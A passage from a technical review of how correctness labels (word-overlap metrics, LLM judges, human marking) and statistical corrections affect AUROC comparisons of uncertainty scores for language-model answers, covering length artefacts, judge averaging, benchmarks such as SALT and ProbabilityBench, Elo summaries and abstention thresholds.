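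None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, although twelve are within 0.02 of it and chance alone should have put some below. The researchers may have reversed any score that came out below 0.5. This matters for the headline figure of 0.852, because they report that Mistral's perplexity tends to be lower for longer answers (a correlation of −0.42), so it should do badly under a rule that marks long answers wrong. If they did reverse it, the 0.852 is for perplexity with its sign changed, which nobody would use to decide when to abstain.

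*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), which also used a judge, reports an AUROC of 0.712 for perplexity with Mistral-7B on NQ, so perplexity's AUROC with that model is not always as low as 0.584. In that paper, too, semantic entropy beat perplexity, by 0.04 to 0.07 on all six models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. In *The Illusion of Progress*, however, perplexity scored slightly higher for Llama when the prompt included sample answers, averaging 0.784 under the judge compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy.

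### Is length only an artefact?

Answer length did not come last under every judge, so its success cannot be dismissed simply as a side effect of bad marking, though studies differ on how well it performs. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length ranked in the middle under the judge. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's samples had the second-highest average AUROC (0.713, behind 0.732 for semantic entropy). Ielanskyi and colleagues found answer length among the three best scores in 31% of their comparisons when they averaged the marks of several judges, compared with 12.5% for perplexity.

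Wrong answers can actually be longer than correct ones. *The Illusion of Progress* offers two possible reasons: a model that doesn't know the answer adds context to keep its text coherent, and an early mistake leads to further ones. Either would make length a real warning sign under any marking method. For Mistral, the AUROC of answer length averaged 0.908 under ROUGE and 0.644 under the judge. Measured against the judge's labels, more than half of length's lead over chance (0.5) under ROUGE was an artefact of ROUGE. The rest may be real, though it may also include some length bias in the judge.

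How well response length predicts errors depends heavily on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs for length of 0.757 to 0.965 on competition mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Harder mathematics problems take longer to work through and more often end in a wrong answer. Marking may have inflated the multiple-choice figures, because the grader counted a response as wrong if it couldn't match it to one of the options, and such responses were longer than average.

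*HalluCXR* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that interpret chest X-rays. Answer length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and 0.898 for Gemini 3 Flash. On narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short, the AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than chance. Adding the model's confidence and the question type to a length-only predictor raised its AUROC only from 0.843 to 0.858.

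This probably explains much of the disagreement. Santilli and colleagues asked for single brief sentences, so wrong answers could not be much longer than right ones. When answers vary more in length, a length baseline can better tell them apart.

A length baseline can also show that a score reflects response length rather than what it seems to measure. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a count of words that can express doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems. But longer responses contain more of every kind of word, and the AUROC fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the part of the count that length could predict.

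Not every score has this problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that uncertainty scores showed no recurring dependence on length, even on a dataset where, for one model, the share of responses with hallucinations rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) compared right and wrong answers of similar length from four models of up to 14 billion parameters that answered from supplied documents. In these matched sets, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530, so it can't explain much of a score's performance on them.

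### Choosing the marking method to favour a score

A researcher who can choose among several correctness functions, each with its own threshold, can pick the one that favours a particular uncertainty score. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this choice can change a score's ranking. They first counted how often each of the 14 scores ranked in the top three when they averaged over several judges. Then, for each score, they looked for the correctness function and settings that gave it the best ranking.

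| Score | Share of top-three places, averaged judges | Share with the most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token log-probability in the answer | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Negative log-probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |
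| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

(The greedy answer is the one a model writes by always taking its most probable token. TokenSAR averages the token log-probabilities but gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning.)

Thirteen of the 14 uncertainty scores gained from the most favourable marking. Under it, perplexity looks competitive, and answer length ranks in the top three more than half the time. Researchers can do the same thing on a small scale without bad faith, if they try three thresholds, find that a new method does best with one of them and consider that threshold the most sensible. Published evaluations have used ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, so it is easy to find a precedent.

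The figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what happens in practice, and they aren't evidence that anyone has chosen a correctness function this way. Some increase is inevitable, because picking the best of many noisy rankings raises a score's rank even if no marking method favours it. The two columns don't always seem to cover the same comparisons. A share of 0.125 is two out of 16, but 0.444 can't be a share of 16, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

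The same study compared the rankings of uncertainty scores produced by different correctness functions on CoQA, a dataset of questions about a short text, and on SQuAD. The main divide was between judges and measures that count words. Yet the judges' rankings were closer to those from BLEU and ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, than to those from other versions of ROUGE, even though BLEU and ROUGE-2 both mark many very short answers wrongly. Two marking methods can evidently produce similar rankings without both producing good labels. AlignScore, which had done very well for Santilli and colleagues, ranked the scores differently from every other method. Ielanskyi and colleagues used its small version with default settings, however, and think adjustments might help.

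The experiments also tested judges on COLLIE, a task in which a model has to write a text that satisfies certain constraints and a program can check exactly whether it did. Most correctness functions, including most judges, failed to reproduce the ranking of uncertainty scores that the exact check gave. Only the largest judges came close, and only with a prompt adapted to the task. The reference in COLLIE is just one of countless valid texts, so a judge that checks whether an answer means the same as the reference will reject nearly all the others. Most of the evidence for using judges comes from questions with one short answer.

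### Rankings under human labels

Of the four studies, only Ilia and Aziz's ranked the uncertainty scores by human labels and then checked how far each automated marking method departed from that ranking. They used four models and three sets of questions: TriviaQA, clear questions from AmbigQA and ambiguous ones. A person marked about 100 answers for each of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Ilia and Aziz then classed the automated methods by how well they matched the person, as good if F1 was above 0.7, medium if it was between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad if it was below 0.3.

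Some of the largest changes in rank occurred for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. The best of the seven scores under human labels was semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the answer given. Its average rank was 1.5 under good marking methods, 6.0 under medium ones and 6.3 under bad ones. Predictive entropy ranked last under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67, but under bad methods its average rank was 1.3 and its AUROC was 0.96.

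A likely explanation is the wording of the answers. In this study, predictive entropy depends on how often the ten samples repeat exactly the same text. Samples tend to repeat a bare name or date word for word, while full sentences vary. Exact match accepts only bare answers, so a score that separates bare answers from sentences will look almost perfect, even if it does little to distinguish true answers from false ones.

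Across the 12 combinations, good marking methods gave the truly best uncertainty score an average rank of 1.7, compared with 4.4 for bad methods. But two methods with nearly the same F1 could still rank the scores quite differently, even when both had an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9, because F1 doesn't show which answers a method marks wrongly. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, for example, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 matched people about as well as GPT-5.4-mini did, but its errors seemed to hurt verbalised confidence more, while those of GPT-5.4-mini seemed to hurt sequence probability more.

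Such details should be treated with caution, because a good method makes perhaps 10 to 20 errors on 100 answers, and where these errors fall in a ranking is partly luck. Scores with similar AUROCs will also swap places after very small changes. Some of the disagreement between good methods would probably disappear with 1,000 answers.

### Do informative scores suffer most?

Ilia and Aziz conclude that marking errors do the most harm to the most informative scores. Their published results can be used to test this. The table averages the changes in AUROC over the 12 combinations, or over 11 for the medium methods, because one combination had none.

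| Place under human labels | AUROC under human labels | Change with good methods | Change with medium methods | Change with bad methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Seventh | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

The pattern appears in the results, and for good methods the shrinkage caused by unrelated errors is enough to explain it. If each score's lead over chance shrank by 14%, the three scores would lose 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, which is very close to the observed losses.

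Selection adds to the effect, because the best of seven scores on about 100 answers probably owes some of its lead to luck, and the worst some of its deficit. If all seven scores had a true AUROC of 0.70 and varied independently, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.07 too high on average, and the lowest about 0.07 too low. The real figure must be smaller, since all the scores use the same answers and tend to rise and fall together. Changing the labels with another marking method removes part of the luck, which is enough to move the best score back towards the others. The researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of the answers, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the subsets come from the same answers. Picking the best score on one half of the answers and measuring its change on the other half would remove it.

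But neither effect can explain the last column. Shrinkage cannot raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5, yet the weakest scores gained 0.12 on average and as much as 0.31. Luck can make the best and worst scores look further apart than they are, but removing it should not, on average, reverse their order. Under the bad methods, however, the scores that ranked last by human labels had an average AUROC of 0.70, while those that ranked first had 0.65. The errors of the bad methods must therefore depend on something that also affects the scores.

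The effect of a bad method seems to depend on the kind of score. Sequence probability, its length-normalised version and predictive entropy all depend on the exact wording of an answer. The table draws on 36 changes under bad methods, and 18 of them concern these three scores. The scores gained in 15 of those 18 cases, and the average change across all 18 was +0.13. The other 18 changes concern semantic entropy, semantic confidence, P(True) and verbalised confidence, which depend more on the meaning of the answers or on the model's own verdict. These scores lost in 12 cases, and their average change was −0.09.

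In three of the 12 combinations, the best score under human labels was one that depends on wording. All three of these scores gained under bad marking methods, although they should have dropped if such methods mainly hurt informative scores. In the other nine combinations, the best score was one of the four that don't depend on wording, and it dropped in eight. So the claim holds for good methods, where it follows mostly from arithmetic. Bad methods are more accurately described as favouring scores that depend on wording, which were usually not the best. The published averages cover only the scores in first, fourth and seventh place, so the full results might change the numbers somewhat.

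### What the studies agree on

All four studies found that replacing word overlap with a judge, or with people, can change how the uncertainty scores rank. The study with human labels gives the strongest evidence that word overlap is the method in error. The other three mainly show that the marking methods disagree, and rely on separate checks of how well each method matches people. Their judges also make mistakes. Human checks found that the judge in *The Illusion of Progress* was too strict, so the uncertainty scores' true AUROCs may well be higher than those based on its labels.

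Swapping one judge for another seems to matter less. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* changed the judge and found that the comparison between scores stayed stable. Ielanskyi and colleagues found more variation. When they used one judge at a time, the standard deviation of a score's AUROC across judges, prompts and repeated runs could reach 0.04. The two results are compatible if a stricter judge lowers all the AUROCs together without changing their order. Still, 0.04 is as large as many of the differences papers report between methods.

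Word overlap can be adequate in some settings. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) includes a small check in which one author compared pairs of examples. On short answers, ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a judge all agreed adequately with the author's preferences. The check used ROUGE-L to compare examples, so it avoided one of the measure's main weaknesses, the need for a cut-off between right and wrong. All three methods did much worse on long answers. The four studies provide little evidence about long answers, since most of their questions have answers of a few words.

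The other limitation is the choice of models, since three of the four studies used none with more than 8 billion parameters. Ielanskyi and colleagues included Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, but their test of favourable marking pools all the models, so it doesn't show whether the larger ones behave differently. More recent work on somewhat larger models covers only parts of the question. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* tests models of up to 14 billion parameters but marks its NQ answers only with a judge, and *HalluCXR* tests length on Gemini 3 Flash without comparing marking methods. No study seems to have directly repeated the experiments with a current leading model and marked its answers by overlap, judges and people.

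The results of such a repetition are hard to predict. Stronger models probably follow an instruction to be brief more reliably than Mistral 7B did, which would reduce the part of the problem caused by answer length. But they also make fewer mistakes, which makes AUROC more sensitive to right answers marked wrong.

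## Ways to make labels and comparisons more reliable

Evaluators can average over several judges, check a judge's labels against human labels, correct a result for the judge's known error rates, or choose tasks that a program can grade exactly. Each remedy removes only some errors. For example, averaging makes a result more repeatable but can't show whether it is right.

### Averaging over several judges

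Ielanskyi and colleagues call their method SP-MoJI, for selective prediction using a mixture of judges and instructions. Several judges mark the same answers, with different prompts and repeated random draws. Each set of labels gives its own AUROC, and the result is the average:

$$\xi_{\text{SP-MoJI}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{AUROC}\big(\hat{u},\ \neg J_k\big)$$

$J_k$ is the set of labels from judge call $k$. The uncertainty scores $\hat{u}$ are the same for every call. The judges included Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters, two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3. Under one prompt, the judge checked whether the proposed answer meant the same as the reference answer. The other prompt presented the reference as just an example of a correct answer. The marking cost about $40 in total.

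When Ielanskyi and colleagues drew repeatedly from 14 judge calls per answer, the standard deviation of an AUROC based on a single judge could reach 0.04, a 95% margin of about ±0.08. Using four calls halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further gain. Four independent draws would halve it for any set of judges, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of draws. The experiment therefore shows how many calls it takes to reproduce the average of these 14, but not how close that average is to the truth. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that improvements to an evaluation method are hard to assess directly and that their evidence is indirect.

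Averaging the AUROCs from several judges doesn't remove the shrinkage towards 0.5 that random marking errors cause. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, the true AUROC is 0.85, and five judges each mislabel a random tenth of the answers. Each judge's labels give an AUROC of about 0.78, so the average is also about 0.78. If the judges instead vote on each answer and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on less than 1% of answers and the AUROC is 0.84. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that voting and averaging are not equivalent, and recommend averaging the AUROCs.

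Voting looks better in this example only because the judges' errors are independent. Real judges probably share many mistakes, for example when a reference answer is incomplete, and neither procedure removes shared mistakes.

A mixture of judges can also help evaluators find faulty questions. Those on which the judges disagree most are good candidates for a person to inspect, and Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that evaluators could exclude the problematic ones. This won't find questions on which all the judges agree but are wrong.

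### Checking a judge inside the evaluation

Finding shared errors requires human labels. The usual check measures how often a judge agrees with people, but Ilia and Aziz argue that this isn't enough, because the damage depends on which answers the judge gets wrong. They advise having people label a sample of the answers used in the uncertainty evaluation itself. The evaluator then ranks the uncertainty scores by AUROC, once with the human labels and once with the judge's, and compares the two rankings. For this comparison, Ilia and Aziz use rank-biased overlap, which penalises disagreement more at the top of a ranking, where it matters most to someone choosing a score.

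If the rankings differ, the mislabelled answers can show why. Marking a correct answer wrong lowers an uncertainty score's measured performance if the answer's uncertainty is low and raises it if the uncertainty is high. Ilia and Aziz plot the correct answers marked wrong and the wrong answers marked correct for each score, which shows whether these effects roughly cancel.

They found that about 100 human-marked answers per model and dataset were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. They also estimate an interval for each judge's F1 so that an evaluator can see when the sample is too small. But if 40 of the 100 answers are wrong, the margin of error for a single AUROC is about ±0.09. An evaluator can use a check of this size to detect a judge that reverses the ranking, but not to confirm that a judge preserves a 0.02 difference in AUROC between two scores.

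The check also applies only to the model, task and uncertainty scores it was run on. A new score may depend on a property of the answers, such as length, that none of the earlier scores depended on, and the judge's errors may depend on that property too.

Human checks can change which system looks better. On the original labels of the 240 HaluEval answers, *JEV-as-a-Judge* found its own judge, JEV, slightly more accurate than GPT-6 (87.5% against 86.7%). After people corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 was more accurate (98.3% against 95.8%). JEV then had ten errors and GPT-6 had four, which is too few for a useful AUROC. Correcting labels may therefore show that a test set is too easy for comparing uncertainty scores.

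### Correcting a measured accuracy

A human-marked sample can also supply the numbers for a statistical correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $p$ of its answers:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

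Solving for the accuracy gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 marks 80% of a model's answers right. The corrected accuracy is $0.65/0.80$, or 81%. The raw figure is close because the judge marks wrong a small share of the many right answers and marks right a larger share of the few wrong ones, so the two errors almost cancel. If the same judge marks only 40% of a weaker model's answers right, the errors no longer cancel, and the corrected accuracy is 31%. For this judge, the raw figure is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

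The correction has a price in precision, since sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. With $n$ judge-marked answers, and a human-marked sample of $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

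For the judge in the example, with 1,000 judge-marked answers and 100 human-marked ones of each kind, the 95% margin is about ±5.6 percentage points, compared with a naive margin of ±2.5 points for the raw 80%. More than half of the variance comes from the last term, so including more right answers than wrong ones in the human-marked sample narrows the margin. Lee and colleagues derive the best split, here about 140 right answers to 60 wrong ones, but it reduces the margin only to ±5.2 points.

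If people have to mark 200 answers anyway, an evaluator could report the accuracy on those instead of correcting the judge's estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is better. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can mark an unlimited number of answers, the corrected estimate has the lower variance only if both rates are above about 85%. At 90%, its variance is lower for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two replies is better, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. Judges of short factual answers often agree with people more than 90% of the time, so the correction is more promising there, except for very accurate models.

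The calculation treats the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity describe its agreement with the annotator. The effect can be large. Suppose 80% of the answers are right, the judge is the one from the example, and the annotator mislabels a random 5% of the answers. The judge's specificity then appears to be 0.71 instead of 0.85, because many of the answers that the annotator marks wrong are right. The corrected accuracy is 77%, the share that the annotator marks right. An evaluator who knows the annotator's error rates can correct for these errors, but only by assuming that the judge and the annotator err independently. That assumption is doubtful if both compare the answer with the same faulty reference.

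### Correcting an AUROC

The formula for marking errors unrelated to the uncertainty score can also be solved for the true AUROC:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5 + \frac{\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5}{\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1}$$

PPV and NPV follow from the quantities already estimated. In the example, the judge passes 80% of the answers, and $0.95 \times 0.8125 = 77.2\%$ of all answers are both right and passed. Dividing 77.2% by 80% gives a PPV of 0.965, and the same calculation for the answers the judge fails gives an NPV of 0.797. The denominator in the correction, $\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1$, is therefore 0.76, and a measured AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.83 after correction.

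This correction helps in comparing a score across models of different accuracy, because marking errors shrink the AUROC more for accurate models. It doesn't change the ranking of several scores on the same answers, because they share the same labels and the correction divides each AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same number. It also widens the margin of error. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity and the model with 90% accuracy, the denominator is 0.49, so the margin roughly doubles.

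If the errors depend on the score, the correction can move the AUROC further from its true value. In the earlier example of a rule that marked all long answers wrong, PPV is 1 and NPV is 0.57. The correction raises the good score's measured AUROC from 0.64 to its true value of 0.75. But it also raises the AUROC of the useless score, which was higher for long answers, from 0.86 to 1.13, when the true value is 0.50. An AUROC above 1 is impossible, so in a large sample, a corrected value clearly above 1 means that the errors inflate the score's measured AUROC. A corrected value below 1 can also be badly wrong, but it can't be recognised as wrong in this way.

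Human labels allow a safer correction that does not assume independent errors. For accuracy, prediction-powered inference takes the judge's estimate on all the answers and adds the human estimate minus the judge's estimate on the sample that people labelled. The same method should work for AUROC in large samples. For example, if a score has an AUROC of 0.78 under the judge's labels on 2,000 answers, and on a random 200 of them it has 0.84 under human labels and 0.79 under the judge's, the corrected AUROC is 0.78 + (0.84 − 0.79) = 0.83. Each score gets its own correction, so the ranking of scores can change. However, the correction is only as precise as the 200 answers allow, and if the model is accurate, they may include too few wrong answers to estimate AUROC well.

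### One calibration set for several models

Estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model would save expensive human marking. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the calibration and test sets differ in accuracy, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Fiedler tested what happens when these rates differ between models. The table compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as judge. Positive numbers mean higher accuracy for Gemma, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

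| Estimate of the difference | Biology (truth: +0.048) | Mathematics (truth: +0.003) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Corrected, one shared calibration set | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Corrected, one set for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, one set for each model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

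In biology, Gemma was truly five points ahead of Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. With shared error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The published figures match a J of 0.38, the judge's value on Qwen's answers, since $-0.127/0.38$ is about −0.33. The judge was much worse on Gemma's answers, which produced the raw deficit of 12.7 points, and the shared correction magnified this deficit as if it were a real difference between the models.

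Separate calibration sets removed most of the bias, but the interval for biology became too wide to be useful. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts from the model's accuracy on the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the test set and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the multiple shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead.

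Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, with an interval for the difference. In biology, the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), which would have warned a careful evaluator. In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the shared correction gave a wrong answer with high confidence. These diagnostics can rule out sharing a calibration set, but they can't show that sharing one is safe.

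Comparing uncertainty scores on a single model's answers avoids this problem. The problem remains when researchers compare how well a score works on different models, because correcting AUROC requires each model's PPV and NPV.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Another approach is to avoid judges altogether. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this with two tasks that have exact checks. In BigCodeBench, the model completes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output). In COLLIE, the model writes a text that must meet checkable constraints. Any valid program or text passes, so neither task needs a list of every correct solution.

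Exact checks can also be wrong, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers the fault. Between 7% and 35% of the models' programs were correct, so these AUROCs describe models that usually fail, whereas most models used for factual questions do not. The results also differed from those on question answering. On the coding task, which has longer outputs, EigenScore and a score based on the probability of the greedy answer both did well. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that no score is best for every kind of task.

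### Questions with known probabilities

Ordinary datasets don't record how uncertain a model ought to be. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating the world its questions are about. The model reads a short memo about a paper under review, a company's finances or an AI worker suspected of leaking information, and states the probability of an outcome. A fixed rule determines the outcome from underlying facts, but the memo reveals only some of them. The true probability is the share of cases with that outcome among all the cases that would produce the same memo, with each case weighted by how likely it is.

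The leak scenario is simple enough to work out by hand. A secret tag is one of 26 letters. Half of the time, the worker writes it into a certain position of an otherwise random file name. The memo narrows the tag down to one of $m$ letters, and the letter in that position turns out to be one of them. If the worker leaked the tag, the chance of seeing this particular letter is $1/m$, and if not, it is $1/26$. The probability of a leak is therefore

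$$\frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26 + m}$$

which is 96% if the memo gives the exact tag and 76% if it leaves eight letters.

With such targets, an evaluator can compare each stated probability with the true one without correctness labels. Known probabilities also help reveal flaws in the statistics. When Dai and colleagues applied a standard estimate of calibration error within groups to the exact probabilities, the estimate was above zero at every sample size, although the true error was zero. They also let some AI agents see the test answers. The agents could predict every recorded outcome correctly, but their average accuracy against the true probabilities stayed below the best achievable from the memos.

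The memos come from fixed templates and every outcome is yes or no. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model judges uncertain events from partial information, not whether it can tell that its own free-form answer is false. An uncertainty score could work well for one of these tasks and badly for the other.

### Marking long answers claim by claim

A long answer usually contains both correct and incorrect statements. If four of the forty statements in a biography are false, a user would rather have those four flagged than lose the whole text. Many evaluations therefore split the answer into short claims, use a judge or an entailment model to check each one, and compare these labels with an uncertainty score for each claim.

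Amit and colleagues note that both steps add noise. The sentence "She studied in Vienna under Klimt until 1912" could be split into one, two or three claims, and it may be unclear who "she" is once a claim is taken out of context. Token probabilities belong to the words the model originally wrote, so after splitting, the evaluator also has to decide which of them to assign to each rewritten claim.

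Most claims in a good answer are true, so even a small error rate can make a large share of the judge's "false" labels wrong. Suppose the biography has 36 true claims and four false ones, and the judge labels each kind correctly 95% of the time. On average, it marks 5.6 claims false, 1.8 of which are actually true. If its errors are unrelated to the score, the measured AUROC falls from 0.85 to about 0.74. The judge has only a 13% chance of labeling all 40 claims correctly.

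### SALT and the ranking of small units

To avoid this noise, Amit and colleagues built the SALT benchmark (ICML 2026). Its main results cover six kinds of generated tasks: multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products, predicting the output of a Python function, deducing truth values from logical formulas, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, and collecting all words of a certain kind from a passage. A program labels each line and each smallest meaningful unit, such as a matrix entry, by comparing it with the single correct output.

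The benchmark separates two versions of AUROC. One pools the units of all answers, and the other compares only units within the same answer. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of the ten units in an easy answer and gets nine right, and assigns 30% confidence to each of the ten units in a hard answer and gets one right. With ties counting half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The AUROC within each answer is 0.50, because all its units have the same confidence. A user could use these confidence scores to decide which answer to distrust, but not which of its units to check.

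For many of the more than 50 models, the AUROC within answers was between 0.45 and 0.70 for the smallest units. Scores based on token probabilities performed better than verbalised confidence, and the summed log-probability of a unit's tokens ranked units best.

Some of the weak ranking may come from how SALT aligns answers. It compares units by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, nearly all the later letters can count as wrong, even though the model translated them correctly and should have high confidence in them. The labels therefore depend on which alignment rule people choose, even if a program applies it without error. Amit and colleagues tested an alternative that realigns the sequences and found that it affected certain tasks, but they consider strict positions more realistic.

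Errors within an answer also depend on each other. When 15% of the units so far in an answer were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues changed letters in the models' own DNA answers and had the models continue. Corrupting correct letters made the next letter less likely to be right, and fixing wrong ones made it more likely to be right, though the effect was smaller. The benchmark's 50,000 units therefore carry less information than 50,000 independent questions would. Confidence intervals for these AUROCs should come from resampling whole answers instead of single units.

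Amit and colleagues studied how reasoning raises accuracy but worsens confidence ranking. They compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one of them trained to reason, and also prompted ordinary models to work step by step. The size of the loss in AUROC is unclear. The main text gives a drop of 23.3%, while an appendix gives median losses of about 2% for step-by-step prompts, 5% for reasoning models and 12% for both together. A starting AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.76 with a 5% loss and to 0.61 with a 23% loss.

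There are at least two possible explanations. A reasoning model works out its result before it writes the final answer, so it may assign high probabilities to the answer's tokens because it is copying them, even when the result is wrong. This could affect the scores in SALT, which use only the final answer. Alternatively, reasoning may remove the errors that were easiest to detect. Accuracy and AUROC showed no clear relationship across the models, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but a comparison across different models can't rule it out for a matched pair.

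### Do exact tasks represent ordinary questions?

Models that were accurate on SALT were mostly also accurate on established benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.84 for MMLU-Pro and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The rankings of uncertainty scores were less consistent. Amit and colleagues found that AUROC rankings for lines in SALT had a correlation of 0.68 with those on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro.

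This is to be expected given the tasks. An error in a long matrix product usually comes from a slip in calculation or attention, while a wrong birth year comes from missing or false knowledge. Each SALT task also has a single correct output, so a model's uncertainty is never just about wording. Uncertainty about wording is a main weakness of token probabilities on ordinary questions, and its absence here may partly explain why token probabilities did so well.

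Exact tasks are good for testing a specific claim, such as that a score can locate errors within a long output, because the result doesn't depend on a judge. Researchers choosing a score for factual questions still need to test it on factual questions, with some human labels. Questions with single-number answers might be a useful compromise, because a program can check whether an answer falls within an accepted range, although the reference answers could still be wrong.

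### Tests without correctness labels

Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose tests that don't require marking answers. In an out-of-distribution test, questions are labelled by whether they differ from those a model can be expected to answer. They mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, including SQuAD version 2 questions whose supplied passage does not contain the answer. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the unanswerable questions, and AUROC measures how often an unanswerable question scores higher than an ordinary one.

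A perturbation test damages the input by a known amount. In one such test, researchers shuffled an increasing share of the words in the passage accompanying each question. For each question, they computed the correlation between the uncertainty score and the share of words shuffled, then averaged the correlations across questions.

These labels are exact, but they are a proxy for risk only if stranger or more damaged inputs lead to more errors. A model can still find a name in a shuffled passage, and a score that rises in that case reflects the disorder rather than a wrong answer. The score rankings suggest that this difference matters. Length normalisation hurt in almost every other test but helped in the perturbation test, where answer length was also a very strong score. Ielanskyi and colleagues leave the cause to future work. A score's success in such a test is therefore weak evidence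 that it will be useful for abstention.

### Elo ratings

Testing 14 scores on many models and tasks produces a large table in which almost any score looks best somewhere. To summarise theirs, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrow the Elo system from chess. Every score starts at 1,000 points. The program repeatedly picks a random combination of model and dataset and two random scores, and the score with the higher AUROC wins the game. If the ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

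$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and A's rating changes by $2\,(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Between two scores with equal ratings, the winner gains one point and the loser gives up one. After 100,000 games, the ratings have settled. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that a score will beat the other on a random combination.

The comparison included a random score as a control. It got a high rating on base models, which means the real scores often failed to beat it there. Perplexity performed above average on instruction-tuned models but was not the best score for any particular task.

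Elo ratings are mainly useful for comparing scores that different studies tested on only partly overlapping tasks. If every score is compared with every other on all the same combinations, the Elo order should match the order of average ranks, since both depend only on how many comparisons each score wins. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.10, so small differences that are mostly noise can add up in the ratings. The ratings also depend on the mix of tasks, so a benchmark with more coding problems would favour different scores. If a judge's errors favour one score on every dataset, that score will get a high rating.

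## From a score to a decision to abstain

An uncertainty score ranks answers, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which the system abstains. That choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and on how sure the operators must be that the error rate stays within a set limit.

### The price of a wrong answer

One way to decide is to put a price on errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

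$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

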